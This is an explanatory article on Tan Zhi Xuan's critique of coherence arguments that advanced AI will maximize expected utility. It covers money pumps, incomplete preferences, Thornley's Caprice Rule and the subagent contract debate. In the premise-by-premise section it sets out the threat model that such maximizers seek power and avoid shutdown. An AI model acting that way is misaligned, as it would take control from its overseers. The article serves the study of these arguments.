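# Tan Zhi Xuan's critique of expected utility maximization and coherence arguments in AI alignment

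## The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker who follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome. For each option, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results, then choose the option with the highest total. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form in 1944. Economists have built on it since, as have researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Many alignment researchers have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will be an expected utility maximizer, meaning that its choices will all fit the pattern of maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. They usually support this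 with a coherence argument: roughly, an agent that does not fit the pattern will incur losses it could have avoided, and capable agents do not keep doing that.

Tan Zhi Xuan, who goes by Xuan, criticizes that argument. Xuan is an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS), with a joint appointment at the Institute of High Performance Computing of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Xuan received a doctorate from MIT in 2025 and describes their research as at the intersection of Bayesian modeling, AI alignment and cognitive science.

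The fullest statement of Xuan's critique is Section 3 of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Xuan, publishing as Zhi-Xuan, wrote with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton. The paper came out as a preprint in August 2024 and in the journal *Philosophical Studies* that November. The four present it as a critical review and a research agenda, and say they do not offer a decisive argument for a particular thesis, so much of Section 3 rests on other people's results. Xuan has also made parts of the critique in talks, including one at the Simons Institute in October 2024, and in a September 2024 thread on X, where the researcher Jeremy Gillen pushed back. Other parts are in comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites that host much of the debate on AI safety. In one comment, Xuan replied to an argument that agents would bargain their way toward a single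 utility function, objecting that it holds only where decisions are reversible and chances to trade keep coming up.

### Utilities and axioms

A small case in fruit shows how the arithmetic works. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent values an apple at 1 unit, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple and flip a fair coin, paying one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The expected utility of accepting is

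0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3 × 0.5) = 1.75

against 1 for keeping the apple, so the agent accepts. That one is easy, because either result beats an apple. Now cut the tails prize to a single plum. The agent loses out on tails, but the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which is still more than 1, and an expected utility maximizer still accepts. The units mean nothing in themselves. Double every utility, or add a million to each, and the agent's choices stay the same.

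Why should anyone's preferences fit such a scheme? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered with four axioms about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability on each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, sets them out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X. If both hold, the agent is exactly indifferent.
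- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any probability p between 0 and 1 it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, does not flip the preference.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. So however bad Z is, a small enough chance of it is worth running for a shot at X.

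They proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. An agent that violates even one axiom therefore has no utility function that fits it.

An agent can be "representable" as an expected utility maximizer without computing utilities or even having heard of them. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Apart from options that exceed his remaining budget, Robert's spending must be consistent with a single price on a life, say $500,000. Otherwise, he could save more people by reallocating the same money. An observer can infer such a price from Robert's choices even if he never thinks of a number and finds the idea of pricing a life repugnant.

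### From avoidable losses to utility functions

The theorem assumes the four axioms, so anyone applying it to future machines needs a reason to expect machines to obey them. The usual reason is that an agent that violates them is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

Yudkowsky's version involves a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores for the three toppings can represent these circular preferences. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza when the cook offers to swap it for pineapple for one cent, and the diner pays. The cook then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner ends up with the same slice they would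 have had by refusing every offer, but with one cent less. They have followed a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse in some respect than another available strategy and better in none.

The example rules out circular preferences, but it doesn't determine which topping the diner should like best. Any of the six consistent rankings of the three toppings would stop the diner from losing money.

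Yudkowsky extends the same reasoning from rankings to quantities. In his example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She gave four apples for each orange and got back only two for one and three for the other, so she has lost three apples however much she values oranges. Yudkowsky argues that she can be sure of avoiding such losses across all goods only by trading at rates consistent with a single scale of value, which is a utility function.

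Both examples apply to an agent that is too willing to trade, either in a circle or at inconsistent prices. They don't cover an agent that has no ranking between two options and no exchange rate between them, and most of the later dispute is about such agents.

### The argument, premise by premise

Thornley gives the coherence argument as two premises and a conclusion, and notes that writers on AI risk typically add a further claim about danger. Put together, it runs:

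1. Agents not representable as expected utility maximizers are liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as expected utility maximizers.
4. Such maximizers tend to seek power and resist shutdown, unless their utility function is the right one.

Thornley traces the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who promised in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. He defines a vulnerability as anything in a system's preferences that makes it lose resources without benefit. His example is a traveler who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will spend a lot on taxis between them. This version of the argument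 is appealing because it assumes nothing about how engineers will build the machine. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have an obvious motive to repair any flaw that wastes its resources, and according to Omohundro, a system with every such flaw repaired has a utility function.

Yudkowsky's case rests more on the convergence of a large family of theorems, which start from different ways of not harming oneself and arrive at the same structure. He thinks no rival to expected utility has nearly as broad support. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in a complicated world, so a real machine may well act incoherently somewhere. But if it is much more capable than people, he argues, they will not be able to spot the incoherence. It will look coherent to them, so it may make sense to reason about it as if it had consistent preferences.

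This claim is more modest than the third line of the argument, and harder to refute by pointing out that no physical system is perfectly rational. It still depends on the first premise, because human observers should expect an AI to appear coherent only if any incoherence they could see would always appear self-defeating.

The last step of the argument gives the reason for concern, which is that an agent with almost any open-ended goal can achieve more of it with more resources and less of it after being switched off. Xuan and co-authors cite formal results showing that, for a wide range of utility functions with no time limit, maximizers seek power over their environment and, if they know a shutdown button exists, avoid letting anyone press it. In "Beyond Preference Alignment," a November 2024 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Xuan described how this thinking affected the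 field. They traced to Yudkowsky the idea that intelligence consists in maximizing the expectation of some utility function, and said that if that is right, aligning an AI must be a matter of finding the right function and getting the machine to optimize it. Xuan and co-authors add in the paper that if intelligence implies rationality and rationality implies maximization, then any sufficiently intelligent agent acting on human values must eventually reduce those values to a utility function too.

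### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI risk had cited and found that none of them states the first premise.

Three of them (the von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems) link axioms to a utility function without reference to dominated strategies or exploitation. Dutch book arguments do show that a bettor whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences. Cox's theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as one of the serious results behind his informal demonstrations, also constrains only beliefs.

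The other result Yudkowsky named, the complete class theorem, comes closest. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But its proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish. Thornley finds that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness. Omohundro shows that an agent should avoid cycles and then treats this as if it gave a full ranking, but an agent can avoid cycles while leaving many pairs of options unranked.

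The remaining arguments for the axioms are money pumps. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. These arguments rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, which someone can reject. Thornley does so in the case of completeness, with a choice rule that he says makes an agent with incomplete preferences immune to money pumps. If he is right, Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms would also be weakened, because they assume completeness.

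The post's title annoyed people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that coherence theorems obviously exist and apply to agents that act with a certain kind of coherence, and that Thornley had reached his result by defining the term too narrowly. He compared this to claiming that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Habryka also doubted that the writers Thornley criticized had ever believed such a strong claim. He argued that a very powerful AI could obey the axioms everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up, and this would not weaken anyone's case for AI risk.

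Thornley replied that people may use the phrase however they like. He was disputing the weak claim that any agent not representable as an expected utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation, and he argued that no theorem on the list implies it. He seems to be right, and Habryka's point about vocabulary does not save the premise, because a looser definition lets the theorems keep the name without supporting the inference people wanted to draw from them.

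Two other replies are stronger. Habryka found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete case of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another commenter suggested a few, including a system that judges that ranking all trades would take too much computation, and one that learns its values from people, including the gaps in those values. A further commenter conceded that the theorems are not proof but kept them as a guide to intuition. On this view, expected utility maximizers may be a simple, natural kind of agent, so anyone who searches for the most powerful agent will probably find something close to one. Thornley's post does not refute this conjecture, but supporting it would require evidence about what training and selection produce.

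### Where Xuan objects

Xuan and co-authors make three objections to the argument, granting each time that the previous objection fails. They first argue that an agent can avoid exploitation without conforming to expected utility theory, relying on Thornley and on a later formal treatment by Sami Petersen. They go further than Thornley, who asks only what advanced AI systems will do, and conclude that rationality does not require complete preferences.

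Even if incoherence always carries a risk of loss, Xuan and co-authors dispute the premise that advanced AI will avoid every such loss, because the computation needed for full coherence can outweigh the losses it prevents. And even if full coherence took no extra computation, they say, knowing that an AI maximizes some utility function would reveal little about what it will do, since a great many kinds of behavior fit some utility function. This last objection applies to the inference from maximization to danger, not to the results on power-seeking and shutdown for particular classes of utility function. Xuan and co-authors accept those results and use them as a reason to build a different kind of AI system.

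## Incomplete preferences in people and in rational agents

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Xuan and co-authors argue that people sometimes do neither. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may have a preferential gap, meaning that they prefer neither life to the other but don't think the two are equally good.

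Someone who is indifferent between two options prefers neither, and so does someone with a gap, so it takes a test to tell them apart. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the secure country adds $100 to what a newcomer would earn. A person who was indifferent will now prefer that country, but a person with a gap may still have no preference. In Thornley's examples, someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an extra bill. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to one of them.

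Treating the stuck person as indifferent would break a different axiom. They would be indifferent between the democracy and the secure country, and also between the democracy and the secure country with $100 added, yet they would prefer the secure country with the $100 to the same country without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that this pattern violates transitivity.

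A person can have a preference between two things they haven't yet compared. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing the sums. On this account, a person has a gap in their preferences only if they would still have no ranking after comparing the options.

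### Where gaps come from

Xuan and co-authors trace preferential gaps to incommensurable values, which are values with no common scale on which people can always trade them off. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that people have different aims and obligations in different roles, such as parent and worker, and cannot always measure the values involved on one scale. They also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that people can lack enough reasons to say which option is better overall.

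Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to be comparable besides better, worse and equal. Others think the options cannot be compared, or that "better" is too vague to apply. The view least favorable to Xuan's critique is that one option really is better, or the two are equal, and the person just can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that expected utility theory can handle this last case by having the person assign probabilities to the possible rankings and maximize the average across them. The migrant's hesitation alone can't refute that view, since not knowing which life is better feels much like there being no answer.

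Xuan and co-authors' reply would have to come from their wider account of preferences. In rational choice theory a preference is only an ordering of two options, with no information about why one comes first. Xuan and co-authors argue that people construct these orderings from reasons and values, often using concepts such as beauty or health that describe a thing and evaluate it at the same time. They propose a model of human decisions in three stages:

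1. Evaluate. Separate procedures, one for each value, score or rank the options. For the migrant, one procedure would assess political freedom and another material security.
2. Commensurate. A further procedure tries to combine these assessments into a single ordering that suits the context. Where it can't, it leaves the options unranked.
3. Decide. The person acts on whatever ordering has come out, complete or not.

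The model is meant to describe people, and it allows for habit to replace the three stages some of the time. In this model, a person has a gap in their preferences when the second stage fails. Representing their preferences with a single utility function assumes that this stage never fails. But the model doesn't establish that it ever does, as opposed to taking a long time or producing an answer the person distrusts. Whether the second stage ever fails is partly an empirical question.

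Giving up completeness does not mean giving up utilities altogether. In a model that goes back to the mathematician Robert Aumann in 1962, an agent has a whole set of utility functions, U, and likes option p at least as much as option q only if all of them agree:

p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

The migrant might, for example, have two utility functions. One gives heavy weight to freedom and scores staying at 10 and leaving at 6. The other gives heavy weight to security and scores staying at 5 and leaving at 9. Because the functions disagree, the migrant has a preference gap between staying and leaving. If $100 adds 0.1 to each function's score for leaving, they still disagree. With only one function in the set, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility theory.

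### Two experiments on incomplete preferences

Gaps in people's preferences are hard to observe because most experiments make people choose, and a person with no preference will still pick something. Xuan and co-authors cite two studies that avoid this problem in different ways.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, a working paper by Cettolin and Riedl (2015), describes the first. Participants made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with a €15 prize for drawing their chosen color. The mix in one urn was known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the mix in the other was unknown and never changed. Participants could also take a middle option, labeled as indifference, which let a fair random device pick the urn. A person who has settled on one estimate of the unknown urn, say a 50% chance of winning, should be indifferent at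 most once, when the known urn offers the same odds. About half the participants took the middle option several times. When a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone took the middle option repeatedly, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), qualifies this interpretation, since some people may have complete preferences and like leaving things to chance. In a further experiment designed to separate the two explanations, about half of the people with the unusual pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest in a way that fits both. So incompleteness specifically explains the choices of about a quarter of all participants.

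In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people directly how they ranked pairs of gambles. The 639 online participants in their main sample compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could answer that the first gamble ranked higher, that the second did, that they ranked exactly the same, or "I don't know how I rank" them. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the experimenters fed the answers to an algorithm that predicted what each participant would want in a choice they never saw, and paid them according to the prediction. The algorithm ignored every "don't know" answer.

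Of the participants, 39% said at least once that they didn't know. But they gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who used it did so in an average of 3.3 comparisons out of 50. In a version with more complex and ambiguous options, the share of participants who gave the answer at least once rose to 76%. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take. Unclear odds were not the main cause, since 36% of the people who were sure of their estimate of the odds still reported a gap in their preferences, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. The overall share also stayed the same when the experimenters stated the odds outright.

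Participants also answered the same 50 questions with no way to opt out, and 95% of them reversed themselves at least once, stating a strict preference in one round and the opposite preference in the other. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret this as indirect evidence of incomplete preferences. But with 50 questions answered twice, a single slip is enough to put someone in the 95%, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that errors or changing tastes could explain some of the reversals. However, people reversed themselves most on the questions where other participants most often said they didn't know, which is good evidence for their interpretation.

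Xuan and co-authors cite both studies to show that incomplete preferences exist, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of what people prefer. The studies support this, but they also suggest that the approximation is rather good for simple bets, which Nielsen and Rigotti regard as good news for ordinary experiments. Both studies involve small sums of money, where there is only one thing to value. Neither tests a choice like the migrant's, so the link between incomplete preferences and incommensurable values still rests on philosophical argument.

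### The single-souring money pump

People make mistakes, so a defender of expected utility theory can accept every number above and reply that gaps in preferences are a defect that a more capable agent would remove. The standard argument for this is a money pump that Chang suggested in 1997 and that Thornley and Gustafsson both analyze.

A is the Fabergé egg, B is the wedding album, and A− is the egg minus one dollar. The agent prefers A to A−. It has a gap between A and B, and one dollar is too small to close that gap, so it also has a gap between A− and B. The agent starts with the egg and knows in advance which offers are coming.

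1. A trader offers the album for the egg. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers the egg back, in exchange for the album and one dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to A−, so it may accept again.

If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, so accepting both is a dominated strategy. Philosophers call a slightly worsened option "soured," and this pump is named for having only one.

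Unlike the diner in Yudkowsky's pizza example, this agent has no positive reason to keep trading. It may accept or refuse at either step, and one refusal is enough to avoid the loss. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor swindle, since the trader might only swap an album for an egg.

Thornley removes the remaining risk with a policy he later named the Caprice Rule. An agent following it never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. At the second step, the agent has already given up A, which it prefers to A−, so it refuses A− and keeps the album.

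Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent take the worse of two options it can rank, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between P and Q. The rule excludes P, because the agent prefers A to P, and so leaves only Q. If the agent preferred P to Q, then by transitivity it would prefer A to both, and with foresight it would have kept A in the first place.

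A simpler defense is to trade only for something strictly better than what one has. Thornley finds this rule in an earlier post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth and notes its drawback. If the second offer were the egg *plus* a dollar, the agent could get it only by first accepting the album. It would refuse that first trade and miss a free dollar.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

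Gustafsson has a second money pump, meant to exploit agents that avoid the first. It depends on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. Under this principle, options that are no longer available are irrelevant, like sunk costs.

By that reasoning, an agent holding the album is not irrational to take A−, because the free egg is gone and the agent has no preference between the album and A−. Yet accepting both trades is irrational, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. The second trade isn't irrational, so the first must be. He also holds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will do later. So the first trade is irrational even if the agent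 would have kept the album afterward.

The result is a rule of precaution: don't give up an option if doing so leads to a choice between a soured version of it and something you don't prefer to that version. An agent that obeys this rule is safe from the first pump. But now suppose it holds the egg and faces these offers, each of which comes only if it refuses the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, with no further offers.
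2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Choose between keeping the egg for free and taking the album minus $1.

The agent reasons backward. At the last step it has a gap, so it might take the album minus $1. At the third step, the rule of precaution therefore requires it to take the album while it can. The second step is then in effect a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, where it again has a gap and might choose either. So at the first step, the rule requires it to pay $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2 later. This time its preferences and the rule together force it to pay, although it could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every offer.

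An agent following the Caprice Rule refuses to spend $1, and having refused the egg minus $1, it won't accept the egg minus $2. It can then take the album. If it turns that down too, the rule excludes the album minus $1, so it keeps the egg. As Thornley says, the agent is immune to this pump as well. But its immunity depends on remembering what it turned down, and under Gustafsson's principle, past refusals are irrelevant to what is rational now.

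### From predicting agents to denying a requirement

Thornley and Gustafsson can therefore both be right, because only Gustafsson is making a claim about what rationality requires. The principle counts against Thornley's prediction about advanced AI systems only if such systems' choices will in fact not depend on options that are no longer available. That is easy to doubt, because remembering those options protects an agent from loss and leaves it no worse off by its own preferences. A capable agent might well remember them whether or not philosophers think rationality requires it.

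In a footnote, Xuan and co-authors go "one step further" and argue that Thornley's reasoning, together with Petersen's later formal treatment, gives strong reason to doubt Decision-Tree Separability itself, and so to doubt that rationality requires the axioms at all. They add that many decision theorists already reject completeness as a requirement and ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible," meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without contradiction.

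This reply fails as a refutation because it seems to beg the question. Gustafsson assumes that past options don't matter to what is rational now, and the reply describes an agent that does well by letting them matter. He says his arguments are not about which preferences are useful, so he can agree that the Caprice Rule saves money and still deny that the agent would be irrational to break it. He also considers a similar rule, under which an agent sticks to a plan unless it prefers to deviate. He objects that if the agent has no preference for sticking to the plan, it is hard to see why dropping it would be irrational.

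But the burden of proof is on Gustafsson, because he is trying to establish a requirement on all rational agents. His argument for completeness uses ten principles, while his argument that preferences must not be cyclic uses six. A critic who has a reason can decline to accept one of the ten without proving it false.

A fairly good objection is that, under Gustafsson's rule of precaution, an agent that is *certain* it will keep the album acts irrationally in accepting it, merely because someone will later make an offer that the agent is sure to refuse. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling. He attributes the puzzlement to the thought that an agent certain to follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to depart from it later, and he rejects that thought because it conflicts with Separability. This reply is circular because it assumes Separability, the principle it is meant to defend.

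Giving up Separability would also change less than one might fear. The sunk-cost reasoning behind it is most convincing when the agent's present preferences already settle what to do. In a preferential gap, something else has to settle the choice, and it isn't clear why a coin flip should be acceptable but a memory of past options should not. One could keep the principle for every choice that present preferences decide, and let past options count only in the rest. Gustafsson's main argument against circular preferences would still work, because the agent in that money pump has a strict preference at every step.

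So Xuan and co-authors' footnote is about right, but the main text's flat claim that coherence "is not rationally required" is stronger than their argument supports. Doubt about one premise leaves Gustafsson's conclusion unproved but doesn't show that it is false, and someone who finds the sunk-cost reasoning compelling even in a preferential gap has no inconsistency to fix. Thornley's prediction doesn't depend on settling this. It requires advanced agents to follow something like the Caprice Rule while keeping their preferential gaps.

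## Whether an agent would complete its own preferences

Thornley's prediction fails if a capable agent with preferential gaps would choose to get rid of them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that it would. Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier, when he saw nothing wrong with a system that refuses to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. He changed his mind because of a conversation with the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who retells it in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

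### The contract argument

Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, the committee is the two of them sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the two vetoes together can keep them from an improvement they both want.

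Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. Whether this suits both of them depends on how often each trade comes up. If offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni are much more common than the other trade, David will lose a lot of anchovy pizza. So when they sign, they use a random draw to decide whether each of them gives up his veto, and they set the odds to keep the overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same. The only net effect is to shift some probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

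Suppose, using made-up numbers, that lifting John's veto would move 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy, and lifting David's would move 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. John then always lifts his veto, and David lifts his half the time. Anchovy gains 10 points and loses 10, so on net 10 points move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man's expected utility rises by 0.1. If David always lifted his veto, he would gain nothing on average and John would gain 0.3.

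A utility function can now represent the pair's choices, whichever way David's draw comes out. If he gives up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they rank anchovy and pepperoni equally, both above mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers option B (pepperoni) to option A (mushroom), but has no preference between a third option C (anchovy) and either of them. The egg and the album from the previous section also fit this definition, as does any preferential gap that survives a small improvement to one side. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always fill in its gaps, perhaps at random, in a way that shifts some probability from one option to another that it originally preferred. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, the options can be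 sorted into tiers, with no preference between options in the same tier, and numbering the tiers gives a utility function. So an agent would have a reason to keep changing itself until a utility function describes its preferences.

They present this as an intuitive sketch, and note that the deal might fail if the two parties expect different offers or if bargaining breaks down. Even a successful deal would produce only a ranking of pizzas, while the coherence argument needs a ranking of lotteries over pizzas. An expected utility maximizer must also satisfy independence. When a commenter raised this, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into independence much.

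### Looking ahead instead of signing a contract

John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell point out this oddity themselves, and Thornley's reply starts from it.

Suppose the pair have mushroom, and someone will offer them anchovy and then, only if they accept, pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy, so they are never offered pepperoni. This is a single-sweetening money pump, in which the agent misses out on an improved, or "sweetened," version of what it already has. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blames the loss on the veto rule, not the preferential gaps.

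Under the full version of his Caprice Rule, an agent considers future trades as well as past ones. It rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something at least as good on all of its utility functions and better on at least one, then picks arbitrarily from the rest. Here the possible results are mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni, and the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It therefore accepts the anchovy, then either keeps it or trades it for pepperoni. Since it never ends up with mushroom, a contract would not improve the result.

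An agent that can't foresee the second offer may well keep the mushroom. Thornley argues that such an agent doesn't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell had suggested that a designer or a training process could take future offers into account on behalf of a short-sighted agent. Thornley grants that this could produce complete preferences, but objects that it is no longer an argument that capable agents will notice their own losses and change their preferences to avoid them. He adds that human designers who want preferential gaps could try to put them in.

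Even for such a designer, filling in a gap may not help. Suppose two money pumps are equally likely. In one, an improved A is available only to an agent that first picks B, and in the other, an improved B is available only to an agent that first picks A. If a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. The designer can lower this figure by fixing the agent's choice only if one pump is likelier than the other.

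A commenter made the good objection that Thornley's point about unforeseen losses would also excuse circular preferences. An agent that sees only one trade at a time can go around Yudkowsky's circle of pizza toppings forever, satisfied at every step. The commenter expects advanced agents not to do this because something has selected against the losses. If so, what matters is which preferences training rewards. That depends on the training methods, and a money pump argument can't establish it.

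Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley replied that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, which the agent would accept with probability p. Taking the anchovy then gives the agent a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni, and otherwise it keeps the anchovy. If the agent prefers this lottery to mushroom, or mushroom to the lottery, it acts on that preference. If it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

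### Xuan's reply about irreversible choices

Xuan accepted the contract argument, but only for environments that meet two conditions: trades are reversible, and there are multiple opportunities to make them. Their counterexample replaces pizza with life and death. John and David each want to live, and John would rather be free than in prison and rather be in prison than dead. If David is dead, he still prefers that John be free. Consider three states:

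- A: John imprisoned, David dead
- B: John alive and free, David dead
- C: John dead, David alive

The pair prefer B to A. They have no preference between C and either of the others, because John would veto any move to C and David would veto any move away from it. So their preferences are strongly incomplete, just as with the pizzas. A contract like the one above would have them accept offers to move from A to C and from C to B. But the first move would bring David back to life and the second would bring John back. Nobody can offer either move, so the contract gains them nothing.

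The LessWrong user Dweomite replied that irreversibility only sets the probability of certain trades to zero. Suppose John and David know that nobody will ever offer them pepperoni for anchovies. The contract can't help them, but it is trivially true that they would accept every such offer. On this view, a utility function that ranks anchovy and mushroom equally, and pepperoni above both, will match everything they do, even though their preferences are incomplete.

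Xuan answered that it seems wrong to assume a zero probability of trade, and gave another case. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may come with room for only one. Neither would agree to a contract that saves only the other. Xuan expected bargaining to break down and one man to kill the other, which would settle the matter arbitrarily rather than rationally. Dweomite objected that this case has two conflicting goals but no strong incompleteness.

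Dweomite is right about the structure of both cases. On the island, there is no option that the two men lack a preference about and that stays unranked when something else improves. The men could also draw lots, since two selfish people might well prefer an even chance of rescue to a fight that could kill them both. Wentworth and Lorell's contract uses random draws too. The loser of the draw would still have strong reason to fight, but that is a problem of enforcing an agreement between rivals, and a single agent with a preferential gap has no rival.

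Wentworth granted the point about zero probabilities. He wrote that in such a case the agent is indifferent between its original preferences and the completed ones. He expected the exception to matter less in a larger world with many more chances to trade. Xuan thought irreversible choices are common, citing how to live one's life and what kind of society to live in.

Irreversibility alone doesn't block the argument, however. Take the migrant from the previous section, who has one utility function that favors freedom and another that favors security. As an illustration, suppose emigration is permanent and the migrant will choose only once, with an even chance that the secure country will be offering newcomers the extra $100 that day. The expected utilities are:

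| Plan | Freedom-heavy function | Security-heavy function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay either way | 10 | 5 |
| Leave either way | 6.05 | 9.05 |
| Leave only if the $100 is on offer | 8.05 | 7.05 |
| Leave only if it is not | 8 | 7 |
| Flip a coin on the day | 8.025 | 7.025 |

On both utility functions, leaving only for the $100 scores higher than flipping a coin. The chance of staying is one half under either plan, but under the first the migrant never leaves without the money. They have made only one choice and reversed nothing, yet they act as if they ranked leaving with $100 above staying, and staying above leaving without it, which closes the gap in their preferences.

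John and David could do something similar if they signed while both were alive. Suppose only one can survive, and they don't yet know whether John would face prison. They could agree that John survives if he would be free and David survives otherwise. If prison and freedom are equally likely, each man has the same chance of living as under a coin toss, and John never goes to prison.

Xuan's reply shows that the contract fails in the case they describe, but their two conditions are stricter than the argument needs. The argument requires only that the agent might face different circumstances and can plan for them in advance. Such planning may be impossible for some of life's largest choices, because they come only once and in a form nobody foresaw. In those cases, an agent gains nothing from having completed its preferences beforehand.

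### The exchange with Gillen

In September 2024, Xuan announced *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* on X, and Jeremy Gillen challenged its use of Thornley's work. Gillen reposted the thread in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* on LessWrong, calling Thornley's and Petersen's arguments "completely mistaken" in the introduction. Gillen claimed that an agent following Thornley's rule should complete its preferences if it is offered the chance and can also shift the probabilities of its future decisions.

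Xuan pointed to their earlier comment about irreversible trades. After reading Gillen's money pump, they also rejected the step of assigning probabilities to future decisions. They said that without this step, the agent doesn't have to complete its preferences and can instead plan in advance to end up with either the sweetened option or the option it can't compare with the sweetened one.

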